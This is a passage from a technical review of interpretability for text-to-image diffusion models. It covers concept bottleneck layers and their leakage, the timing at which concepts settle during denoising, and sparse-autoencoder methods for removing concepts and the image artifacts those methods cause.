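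| Method | Ten bird concepts | Eight face concepts | Forty face concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Concept layer trained from scratch | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Autoencoder, swapping scores | 25.8 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| Autoencoder, with search | 37.3 | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| Concept controller, with search | 45.4 | 41.8 | 41.3 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report an average gain of about 25 percentage points over the earlier work and training that is 4 to 15 times faster. They couldn't reproduce the earlier results with the released code, so the first two rows repeat the published numbers, which came from different classifiers. This makes the comparison less exact, but the differences are large enough that the ranking is probably right.

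The best method in the table has no bottleneck. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the controller steers better but gives up built-in interpretability. High steering scores therefore can't show that concepts need to be built into the model, since a probe on an unmodified model can score higher.

The scores also leave out side effects. A face that smiles after the switch counts as a success even if its hair has changed colour, and Kulkarni and colleagues saw hairstyles change in some of their examples. They checked the classifier's judgments against people's, using images from a GAN. For "smiling", the classifier found that 66% of switches had worked and people found 77%. For "female", the figures were only 17% and 18%, so an average across concepts can hide large differences between them.

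A newer design, *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026), has a bottleneck without named concepts. It attaches a small network to a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. The network turns the prompt into a short code, 16 numbers by default, and uses it to adjust activations in the middle and the enlarging half of the U-Net. One dial controls how strongly the image takes on an artistic style. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, turning up the dial steadily strengthened all four styles that Wu and Summa tried. This is useful for control, but the numbers in the code don't stand for anything people can name, so they can't help explain a faulty image.

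### Information that takes another route

A concept layer explains an image only if each unit encodes its own concept and nothing else, and the rest of the network doesn't get that concept from elsewhere. Researchers who study bottleneck classifiers call violations of the first condition leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish between units that contain extra information about the classifier's final answer and units that contain extra information about other concepts.

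Suppose that a "smiling" unit outputs 0.9 for smiling women and 0.8 for smiling men. Both values count as "yes", so the unit's accuracy could be perfect, but the difference between them still gives later layers information about gender. If a user sets the unit to 1, that information changes along with the smile.

To measure the first kind, Parisini and colleagues compare what the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the final answer $y$ with what the true concept $c_i$ reveals:

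$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. A score of zero means the unit reveals no more than the true concept would.

Measuring accuracy can't reveal the problem. In one test on simple synthetic images, Parisini and colleagues trained two classifiers that both predicted the concepts and the final answers perfectly. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true values. The first classifier stayed as accurate as a model trained on true concepts, but the second fell 67 percentage points below that model. The second classifier's later layer had learned to use information in the units besides the concepts themselves.

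The generative version's pairs of vectors come from a classifier design called concept embedding models. Parisini and colleagues argue that this design leaks by construction, because a vector with many numbers has room for more than one yes-or-no concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for such models of 0.098 for the final answer and 0.024 between concepts, about twice those of plain bottlenecks (0.052 and 0.012). Each score comes from a single training run. Another design in the same comparison scored almost zero, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer directly from the image, so a low leakage score alone does not show that a model uses its concept layer.

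Image generators raise the same concern about the free channel. The orthogonality loss is meant to keep named concepts out of it, but two vectors can be at right angles and still contain the same information. Suppose the "smiling" mixture is (1, 0) for smiling faces and (−1, 0) for others, while the free channel is (0, 1) for smiling faces and (0, −1) for others. The cosine similarity is zero for every face, so the loss adds no penalty, yet the free channel identifies every smile. If the enlarging half relies on the free channel, switching the named unit has no effect. This could be one reason so many switches failed.

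Kulkarni and colleagues' third training goal addresses this more directly. The unnamed numbers stay the same when the researchers change a concept's score, so the decoder can change the image only by using that score. For a GAN that learned from CLIP's labels, adding this goal raised the rate of successful switches from 6.5% to 20.6%. With labels from better classifiers, it raised the rate only from 38.7% to 40.3%.

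The U-Net's shortcuts are another route around the concept layer. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept these shortcuts because they preserve the structure of the picture. They built a concept layer into a latent diffusion model and used it to edit photographs of faces, adding some noise and then removing it with one concept changed. This worked for smiles in 97.9% of cases, far more than in the earlier tests. However, the task is easier in some ways because it starts from a real face, and the method also uses guidance to exaggerate the effect of the changed concept.

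When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, the edit worked in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for a rival method that forced the change with an external classifier. They regard this as a strength, because bearded women are rare in the training photographs and the rival's beards looked pasted on. For someone debugging the model, though, the low rate is a reason to be cautious about what the name "beard" implies. The unit's effect depends on the rest of the face, and the model can get information about the rest of the face through the shortcuts and through $h$, from which it computes both of the unit's vectors. The failed edit is still useful for debugging because it shows that the model has tied beards to men.

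Closing every route for leakage may not be practical. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes connections that bypass a bottleneck as a direct path for leakage, but notes that forcing a classifier to use only its concepts can make it much less accurate. The ruined images from the GAN without a free channel suggest that this trade-off is even worse for generators.

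### Choosing and labelling the concepts

Someone has to write the list of concepts for the layer. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, consider this an open problem even for classifiers, where the list needs to cover only what separates the classes. They replace the list with a written caption of each image and classify from the caption alone. This offers less to a text-to-image model, which already starts from a written description and still sometimes gives a color to the wrong object.

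Some unlisted concepts can be recovered from the unnamed part of the layer. Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated individual numbers in that part of their autoencoder, and found one number for earrings and another for sunglasses, neither of which was on their list. Users of ordinary SAEs search through unnamed units in the same way, so building in a list doesn't remove the need for this search.

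Every listed concept also needs labels. Ismail and colleagues found that their GAN could be steered as well with labels for about 20% of its training images as with labels for all of them. Kulkarni and colleagues can use CLIP to label the images instead, but their main results use classifiers trained on labelled photographs. The table shows results for a GAN that generates faces, using labels that take less work to produce.

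| Source of labels | Accuracy of the predicted concepts (%) | Successful switches by swapping (%) | Successful switches by search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on labelled photographs | 86.0 | 40.3 | 61.7 |
| CLIP with 128 labelled photographs | 76.1 | 21.5 | 38.7 |
| CLIP with no labelled photographs | 67.3 | 20.6 | 29.2 |

So the method works without human labels, but at about half the success rate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in classifiers. Labels from vision-language models sometimes differed considerably from human ones, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The classifiers could still give correct final answers using poor concepts, so a developer who checked only those answers wouldn't notice that the concepts were poor.

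Faces and birds suit this approach because one short list of concepts applies to almost every image. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) extends it to molecule design, another specialised field. But prompts written by the public can mention anything, and their meaning depends on how the concepts combine. Separate units for "blue", "pizza" and "table" can't show which object is blue, a limitation they share with El Harzli and colleagues' concept lists. Giving a combination its own unit would require labels for that combination too.

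A model can also be built to be interpretable without a list of named concepts. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) builds a text-to-image model from B-cos modules, which are designed so that people can trace how each part of the input contributed to the output. The model is meant to give insight into how well an image matches its prompt, so it is more relevant to the misplaced blue than a list of facial attributes is.

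### Removing a concept and retraining

Work on classifiers shows what the missing half of the debugging would involve. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) used pictures of birds in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. A classifier can score well on these by recognising the background. Its concept layer shows this, because "beach", "sea" and "forest" are among the concepts that contribute most to its answers.

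Six people inspected the concepts and marked those they considered irrelevant to the task. The researchers removed the marked concepts and then retrained the classifier with a method called CBDebug. It scores every training picture for the marked concepts and compares the real pairs of background and bird with pairs in which the birds have been shuffled. A small model estimates the probability $\eta$ that a given pair comes from the shuffled set, and the picture receives the weight

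$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so $\eta$ might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird in a forest is unusual, so $\eta$ might be 0.8 and the weight 4. The unusual picture counts 16 times as much in training, so the background stops being a reliable shortcut. CBDebug also blends images of the unwanted concepts into some of the typical pictures.

The researchers tested two kinds of classifier, one whose concepts are words and one whose concepts are patches of training images. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

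| Stage | Concepts as words (%) | Concepts as image patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 25.8 | 71.9 |
| Marked concepts removed | 13.9 | 74.4 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 51.9 | 79.4 |

Removing the concepts made the first classifier worse, probably because it had few useful concepts left to rely on. Ordinary retraining helped it somewhat, but new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo" replaced the old ones. CBDebug did better on both classifiers, although the 51.9% is an average over sessions with a standard deviation of 16 points. Enouen and Galhotra chose datasets whose shortcuts were already known, which let them check the repair.

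For the model that draws full cups, the equivalent would be to correct the "empty" labels, retrain, and have a separate judge count the empty cups in new images. If the fault were an unwanted concept, deleting its unit would leave the free channel and the shortcuts in place. After retraining, the concept could return through either one without appearing in the concept layer, so checking for it would also require examining the images.

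## When during generation a concept is fixed

The denoiser runs every layer again at each step, on a latent that gets steadily cleaner, so the middle block produces 50 activations in a 50-step run. Suppose a probe can detect a blue table in the middle block at step 30, but nothing done after step 10 can turn the table brown. The probe would be accurate, but it would detect the problem too late to fix it, so a diagnosis needs to identify the step as well as the part of the network.

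Researchers usually call a concept fixed at a given step if changing the prompt or the activations from then on no longer changes the concept. In another sense, many of these models fix the whole image at the start, because they use deterministic samplers and the starting noise and the prompt together determine the result.

### Three snapshots of one run

Tinaz and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200,000 prompts and stored activations from three blocks in and around the middle of the U-Net at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of block and step. To name the features, they generated images from another 40,000 prompts and used image-recognition software to outline and label the objects. They named a feature after an object if the region where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object's outline.

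The method uses these names to predict the image's layout. At each position in the grid, it compares the names of the most active features with a noun from the prompt. Positions with a close match form the predicted outline. Predictions made using only middle-block activations from the first step, before the model had removed any noise, had an average intersection over union of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished images. At that point, the model's own estimate of the final picture was still a featureless blur.

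The score of 0.26 is modest, and Tinaz and colleagues do not report what a trivial guess would score. In the DAAM experiment, which used different images, a map covering the whole picture scored 0.20. Accuracy rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off, partly because the software's outlines were often worse than the predictions.

Their interventions are better evidence about timing. In one test they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to one quarter of the image by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. In another they added a feature for a cartoon look, a painting or a beach scene at every position. Early edits covered the first 40% of the run, middle edits the next 40%, and late edits the last 20%.

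| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter (%) | Images closer to the chosen style (%) | Average gain in similarity to the style | Overall change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23 | 78 | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Chance in the first column is 25%, so late edits had no effect on position and middle edits had little. In one example, a middle-stage edit meant to move a large book to the top left instead turned a teacup there into a second book. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and late edits changed only fine texture.

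The style percentages are inflated because any increase in CLIP similarity counted as a success, and an arbitrary change might pass half the time. The average gain in similarity separates the stages more clearly. The position test also has a weakness, because Tinaz and colleagues used different edit strengths at each stage (4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late). A stronger edit might have moved more objects in the middle stage, although the edits there were already distorting the images.

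Other work suggests that the layout also settles early in newer models. *CAST* (2026) decodes the model's estimate of the finished image at every step and measures how well it matches the prompt. The match rises steeply, then levels off about 11% of the way through the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. The main layout is visible by then. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds stable outlines of large objects in the activations of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 after 20% to 30% of the run. Both results are about when the layout can be detected, so they don't show that it can no longer be changed.

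### Changing the prompt partway through

Editing the prompt during generation is a simpler way to find out whether a concept can still change. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) start with a base prompt $P_b$, such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen moment they replace it with a concept prompt $P_c$, such as "a realistic photo of an old person", and let the model finish the image. A vision-language model then checks whether the person in the image is old.

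They repeat this from 100 starting noises and for every possible moment $\tau$, which runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished image). The share of images that contain the concept is called concept insertion success:

$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v\big(x_n(P_b \xrightarrow{\tau} P_c)\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is the image from the $n$th starting noise, and $v$ is 1 if the vision-language model detects the concept and 0 otherwise. The numbers $\tau_{70}$ and $\tau_{50}$ summarise each curve. They are the latest moments at which a switch still succeeds 70% and 50% of the time, respectively.

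For accessories such as glasses, SDXL has an average $\tau_{70}$ of 0.53 and an average $\tau_{50}$ of 0.41. SDXL took 40 steps in these tests, so $\tau = 0.53$ corresponds to (1 − 0.53) × 40, or about 19 completed steps, and $\tau = 0.41$ to about 24. A user who adds "wearing glasses" to the prompt after 19 steps will therefore usually get the glasses, but after 24 steps the chance drops to about 50%. If a detector doesn't flag the missing glasses until step 30, correcting the prompt will probably not help, and it would be better to start again.

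Sammani and colleagues drew such curves for about 800 combinations of concept and setting in five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter early. Age and gender could enter around the middle, and accessories even later. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026), which measures when concept-related parts of the cross-attention layers are active, also finds that the timing depends on the kind of concept.

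The window closed earlier and more abruptly in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev than in Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-alpha. For accessories, the odds fell to one half after 47% of the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 59% in SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified flow models, a newer type that mixes image and noise on a different schedule. The same value of $\tau$ can therefore correspond to a different amount of noise, which may explain part of the gap.

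The setting also affected the timing. In SDXL, a baby could be added later to a picture of a playground than to one of a bus stop, and hospital scrubs could be added later to a hospital scene than to a street scene. Unusual combinations generally had to be added early. A blue pizza is an unusual object as well as a matter of colour, so the model probably has to start on it near the beginning. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) reports that concepts emerge gradually and that the timing shifts with the prompt, the resolution and the starting noise, so an average curve is a poor guide to the exact step at which a concept emerges in any one image.

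The two studies' findings on style seem to conflict. Sammani and colleagues found that style has to enter early, whereas Tinaz and colleagues could add it only in the middle. The difference probably comes from how long each intervention lasts. A new prompt guides every remaining step, whereas an early feature edit stops after 40% of the steps and leaves the rest to the original prompt, which doesn't mention the style. The prompt test also counts a cartoon as a success even if the whole scene has been rearranged, so a high score early on doesn't mean that the style can be added without changing the scene.

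Sammani and colleagues found that four vision-language models gave similar curves for six animals and that rewording the base prompt shifted the curves only slightly. They also used the curves to edit images. Switching to the new prompt at $\tau_{50}$ preserved the original image better than NTI+P2P, an established editing method (CLIP similarity of 0.89 versus 0.87), and matched the new prompt slightly better.

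For debugging, the main limitation is how Sammani and colleagues chose the starting noises. They discarded any noise that produced the concept under the base prompt, because they couldn't have attributed the concept to the switch. But someone trying to repair a blue table has the kind of noise they discarded. The reverse experiment, which starts with the concept in the prompt and removes it partway through, is closer to this situation. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, removal tended to stop working considerably earlier than insertion did. Sammani and colleagues consider the removal scores less stable and don't use them as their main measure, but the result suggests that there is less time to correct a fault than the insertion curves imply.

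### Following one feature across steps

Prompt switching doesn't examine the denoiser's activations, so it can't show which ones carry the concept at each step. SAEs can, but Tinaz and colleagues used separate SAEs for different steps. Each SAE learns its own features, so two features with the same number at different steps may not stand for the same thing. To repeat a style edit at another stage, the researchers had to pick the feature whose object names were most similar. The early style edits may have failed partly because the match was poor.

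One dictionary of features for all steps avoids the matching. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained such SAEs on PixArt-alpha, with one adjustment for time. Before encoding an activation $x$, they rescale and shift it by amounts that depend on the step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

Adjusting the SAE for the step number lets it recognise the same pattern in a very noisy activation and a nearly clean one. This modestly lowered the reconstruction error on new data, from 0.0123 to 0.0102. The step number mattered more in *DifFRACT* (2026), which trains similar sparse networks on FLUX.1-schnell. Without it, the networks for the word vectors had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

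Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the dictionary across four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps, which let them track a concept through the network. In the block that SDXL users associate with composition, they compared each concept's five most important features with those at the start of the run. The average overlap fell from 0.75 to 0.49 as generation went on. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, features in the composition block were strong early and then faded, while features in a later block grew. An edit aimed at the features that were most important at the start could therefore miss much of the concept by the end.

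The same horse is thus represented by different features at different steps, even in a shared dictionary. The dictionary also describes everything present at each step, including what the model carried over from the previous step, so it is hard to see when something new appears.

### Keeping only what is new at each step

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the carried-over part before training the SAE. They recorded activations from the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six moments, about ten steps apart, for 50,000 images. For each pair of neighbouring moments, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the later activation $a_i$ from the earlier one. The residual is the part that the formula gets wrong:

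$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

On the validation images, the formulas alone explained 67% of the variance in the later activations, so most of a layer's activation at one moment can be predicted from the previous one. The SAE, called ReSAE, receives the first activation and the five residuals joined into one vector, $[a_0, r_1, \ldots, r_5]$. Each of its 3,840 features therefore describes the course of the activation over the whole run.

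Suppose blue enters at the third moment with a strength of 4, and the formula predicts that each value will be half the previous one. The activations are 0, 0, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. An SAE trained on these numbers needs a feature spread over the last four moments. The residuals are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 and 0, so a ReSAE feature can describe the same event with a single entry. Running the formula forward from that entry recovers the original activations.

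This has a drawback. The table compares ReSAE with three other designs, all with roughly the same number of active features per trajectory. The last two columns come from a test in which Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt during generation and tried to recover when the switch happened.

| SAE design | Variance of residuals explained | Variance of raw activations explained | Switch located, all features (%) | Switch located, five features (%) |
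|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.31 | 0.47 | 45 | 40 |
| One SAE on whole raw trajectories | 0.18 | 0.58 | 31 | 33 |
| One dictionary shared by all moments | 0.20 | 0.53 | 35 | 32 |
| Separate SAEs on the residuals at each moment | 0.33 | 0.44 | 63 | 42 |

ReSAE explains more of what changes in the activations than the SAE trained on raw trajectories (0.31 against 0.18), but less of what the activations contain (0.47 against 0.58). The raw version is therefore better suited to listing the contents of an activation, and ReSAE to finding when a concept appeared.

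Yeung and colleagues also report that 64% of ReSAE's features concentrate at least three-fifths of their activity on one transition between moments, compared with 4% for the raw version. That measure uses ReSAE's own prediction formulas. The gap was much smaller, 59% versus 37%, when they simply subtracted each moment from the next.

### A test with a known answer

For the switching test, Yeung and colleagues took 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, the editing benchmark of Surkov and colleagues. They generated an image from the first prompt, then restarted from the same noise and switched to the second prompt after 9, 19, 29 or 39 of the 50 steps. They used a simple classifier to predict when the switch happened from the differences between the two runs' SAE features in the region of the edited object. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

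Early switches change the image more, so a classifier could identify when a switch happened from the size of the difference alone. When Yeung and colleagues removed that clue by scaling all differences to the same size, ReSAE rose to 54% and the SAE on raw trajectories fell to 27%. The activations without any SAE gave 60%, so ReSAE's features retain most of the available information about timing.

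They also tried to read the moment directly from the features, without a classifier. They took the five features that changed most and added up their time profiles:

$$E_i = \sum_k |\Delta h_k|\,\rho_{k,i}$$

Here $\Delta h_k$ is the change in feature $k$, and $\rho_{k,i}$ measures how much that feature acts at transition $i$. The estimated moment is the first transition where $E_i$ reaches half its maximum. ReSAE was right 60% of the time. The raw version assigned nearly every switch to the first transition, so it was right 25% of the time. The 60% calls for some caution because the analysis Yeung and colleagues specified in advance, which weighted the features differently, gave 36%.

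Even with that reservation, the switching test is stronger evidence than a gallery of images. The researchers knew the correct answer for all 1,160 cases, including those where the method failed, and a method with no information about timing would have scored 25%. A gallery can be less representative. The researchers' selection rule picked out eight ReSAE features that act late in the run, and only one had top images that shared an object. That feature responds to necklaces on display busts, which appear in all six of its top images. It looks like a clear case of a late-forming concept, so a reader who saw only that feature would get too favourable an impression of the late features.

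ReSAE's five features could show when an edit happened, but they identified the kind of edit no better than chance. When the classifier could use all features, separate SAEs located the switch best, because each of their features belongs to a single moment and its activity therefore indicates the time. But none of those features can be followed through the run. When Yeung and colleagues repeated the experiment on a diffusion transformer, ReSAE beat an SAE modelled on TIDE by 62% to 54% with five features. However, the size of the difference alone gave the right answer in 85% to 90% of cases there, so that version of the test is weaker evidence about the features.

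### Putting a date on a fault

None of these three studies tried to find the point in generation at which a naturally occurring fault, such as the blue table, arose. Their methods would give different information about such a fault.

With a separate SAE for each step, a researcher could check whether features for "blue" are active at the table's position, and whether subtracting them still changes the table's colour. They could do this only at steps for which someone had trained an SAE. With SAEs for only three steps, they might learn only that the blue appeared sometime in the first half of the run.

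Prompt switching can find the last step at which a new prompt still changes a concept. A researcher would start each run with "a blue pizza on a table", switch to "a blue pizza on a brown table" at a later step each time, and note when the table stops turning brown. The table may have started turning blue long before that step, so the test shows how long a repair remains possible rather than when the fault began. The method needs no access to activations, but it requires control over the prompt during generation, which image services don't normally offer. It also doesn't work on models that generate an image in one step.

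ReSAE comes closest to identifying when a concept arrives, but it compares two runs that are identical up to some moment, and a natural fault has no matching run. Comparing "a blue pizza on a table" with "a pizza on a table" wouldn't solve this, because the prompts differ from the first step. When Yeung and colleagues used the second prompt from the beginning, ReSAE assigned 260 of the 290 differences to the first transition, which was correct but would be little help in debugging. A researcher could instead inspect the time profiles of the features active where the table appears in the faulty run, though the switching test doesn't show how reliable that would be.

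Some faults can be detected early in generation. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) shows an image in which the attention for "bird" is scattered in the early steps and the finished bird is badly drawn. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reports that, in video models given unusual combinations, an internal measure separated failing from successful prompts as clearly in the first quarter of the steps as at any later point, though the sample had only 47 prompts. The method in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses early signs like these to predict partway through whether the image will match the prompt, and restarts from different noise if it predicts a mismatch. This saves computation and may well produce a correct picture, but it doesn't fix the cause.

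Timing can also guide a repair. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) describes a model that fails to draw a scene with a wolf and a bat. Starting with "dog" and "bird" and switching to "wolf" and "bat" later produces the right picture, because the early steps only have to establish a layout with one animal on the ground and another in the air. When the temporary prompt used a rat instead of a bird, the layout had no flying animal, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

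An error that appears early in generation can still have several causes. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder's vectors are the same at every step, so a mistake in them is present from the first one. The starting noise and cross-attention also act from the first step. If the blue reaches the table at the beginning, the researcher still has to change each of the three separately to find the cause.

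## Whether detecting a concept is enough to change it

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) try to remove a concept by finding the SAE features that respond to it and turning them down during generation. To remove horses, for example, they would turn down features that are active only on horses. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that detecting a concept and changing it are separate abilities. In their experiments, turning down a concept's features often removed the object but also damaged the picture.

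### Turning a feature down

Cywiński and Deja used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles that includes a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one SAE for objects and another for styles, each on a single cross-attention block in the upsampling half of the U-Net. The training activations came from 81,600 prompts and all 50 denoising steps.

To find the features for horses, they compare each feature's share of the total activity in images with and without horses:

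$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{horse}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{horse}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{other}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ at a given step. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in horse images and 0.05 in the others, and the strengths of all features add up to 5 in both cases. Its score is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. A feature for outdoor light that averages 0.6 in both sets scores zero, even though it is stronger than the horse feature.

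During generation, they look for positions where a selected feature's strength $f_i$ is above its overall average, and replace it with

$$f_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i^{\text{horse}} f_i$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ is negative, so the rule makes the feature's strength negative instead of setting it to zero. With $\gamma = -10$, a strength of 2 becomes −10 × 0.5 × 2 = −10. This lowers it by 12, while switching the feature off would lower it by only 2. Feature strengths are normally zero or positive, so the decoder receives a value it would not get in ordinary use.

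The selected features detect objects well. A simple classifier could identify the object with high accuracy at most denoising steps, using fewer than two features per object on average. Its inputs were activations from the run without the prompt, so it could not rely on the object's name. Heat maps showed that the object features were active on the object in every style.

Suppression worked well for styles, with a multiplier of −1 for every style. Afterwards, the benchmark's classifier missed the unwanted style in 96.8% of images and still recognised 98.7% of the other styles and 98.1% of the objects. The method's average score was higher than that of any of the nine older methods in the comparison. Objects were harder, and Cywiński and Deja had to tune the multiplier for each one. The classifier missed the unwanted object in 84.2% of images, but it recognised only 76.8% of the styles that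 should have remained. SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights of the image model, did better on objects. Published averages for SAeUron on objects range from 82% to 90%, so small differences between it and other methods mean little.

The method uses a single SAE for all objects and adds only about 10% to generation time, and detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly.

### Giving each concept its own features

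If one feature responds to both dogs and cats, turning it down to suppress dogs will also harm images of cats. If five features together represent dogs, suppressing dogs requires finding all five. Later methods try to fix these problems while training the SAE.

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept a single feature. It first trains an ordinary SAE and picks the highest-scoring feature for each concept, then continues training with an extra penalty whenever that concept is present. The penalty is $-\log \sigma(v)$, where $v$ is the chosen feature's raw score and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so the penalty shrinks as the feature responds more strongly. A second penalty discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features. The concept labels come from the prompts, so nobody has to label images. With one feature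 per concept, only the multiplier still needs tuning, which cuts the number of settings to try by 97%.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, let a concept have several features but train the features of different concepts to be separate. Their method, SAEParate, makes whole patterns of feature strengths more alike within a concept and less alike between concepts, giving most weight to image positions that attend to the concept's words. It also adds a layer to the encoder. In a smaller test, the training objective alone raised object removal from 58% to 84%, and adding the layer raised it to 96%, though the layer did not help without the objective.

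Kim and colleagues also tried to remove one combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping other cartoons and other dogs. The last column of the table averages four scores for removal and preservation in this task. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Object–style combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 56.9 |
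| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 51.6 |
| SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

The large gain on combinations is good evidence that shared features cause much of the collateral harm. Kim and colleagues had to adapt SAEmnesia, which was not designed for combinations, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

Lei and Yao apply suppression more widely, subtracting ten features at every block and step their shared dictionary covers. They multiply the subtraction by 5 for nudity and by 10 for other concepts. A multiplier of 1 would roughly cancel the top feature. They also cap the average relative change at each step at 0.2. On 142 test prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 59 images from ordinary SDXL, 16 from the best competing method, and one after Lei and Yao's suppression.

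All these scores come from software that checks whether it can still recognise something. If a detector finds no nudity, the picture might show a clothed person or might just be ruined. A grey smear also counts as a success when the test is whether a classifier still recognises a horse.

### Grey patches in place of horses

Cassano and colleagues measured this damage in their 2026 paper, which criticises their own earlier method, SAEmnesia, and three others. The others are SAeUron; the SAE from Surkov and colleagues' work on SDXL Turbo; and a guided SAE, a supervised design from language-model research that Cassano's group adapted to images.

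They first recorded activations at positions where an SAE had detected the target object, with and without suppression. With a typical multiplier, suppression pushed between 19% and 84% of the values outside the range of the original activations. Activation vectors normally have a length of around 100, but some of the altered ones reached 1,000. Later layers had never received such inputs in training, so they could not be expected to process them correctly.

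They then used a vision-language model to check the images for three kinds of artifact: a blob that clashes with its surroundings, an image of nearly uniform colour, and a faint silhouette on a flat background. It flagged 2% of images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% from SDXL Turbo. With suppression, it flagged between 43% and 61%.

Their alternative uses the features only to find the object. Wherever one of the object's features is above its average, they mark that position in the activation grid and the positions next to it. They then overwrite each marked activation with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image. A position on the horse might receive an activation from the grass or the sky. This needs no multiplier, and every activation is one the model has just produced.

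| SAE | Values outside the normal range (%) | Artifacts, suppression (%) | Artifacts, replacement (%) | Object removed, suppression (%) | Object removed, replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 57.0 | 16.3 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| Guided SAE | 18.8 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 78.1 | 94.0 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7 | 61.0 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

Replacement greatly reduces the artifacts in every row, and in the first three rows it removes objects about as well as suppression or better. It also does less harm to styles. With SAeUron's features, the classifier still recognised 87% of styles after replacement, compared with 74% after suppression.

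The difference was even larger in human ratings than in the software's results. Eighteen people rated 150 images, and the table below gives the share of images in which most raters saw artifacts.

| Judge | No intervention (%) | SAEmnesia's suppression (%) | Replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 90.7 | 10.0 |
| Vision-language model | 10.0 | 39.5 | 14.0 |

The software missed more than half of the damage from SAEmnesia, so the true artifact rates for suppression may be well above 43% to 61%. In a second study, 26 people compared pairs of images. They preferred replacement in 885 of 1,183 judgments, preferred suppression in 42, and thought both images were bad in 231.

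Those 231 judgments show that replacement often fails as well. With SAeUron's features, replacement cut the artifact rate from 98% to 4% for birds and from 75% to 6% for bears, but only from 57% to 53% for dogs, and the rate for humans stayed at 31%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. If they are right, detection is less dependable than their argument suggests. Without the margin of neighbouring positions around the marked area, replacement based on SAeUron's features removed only 49% of objects.

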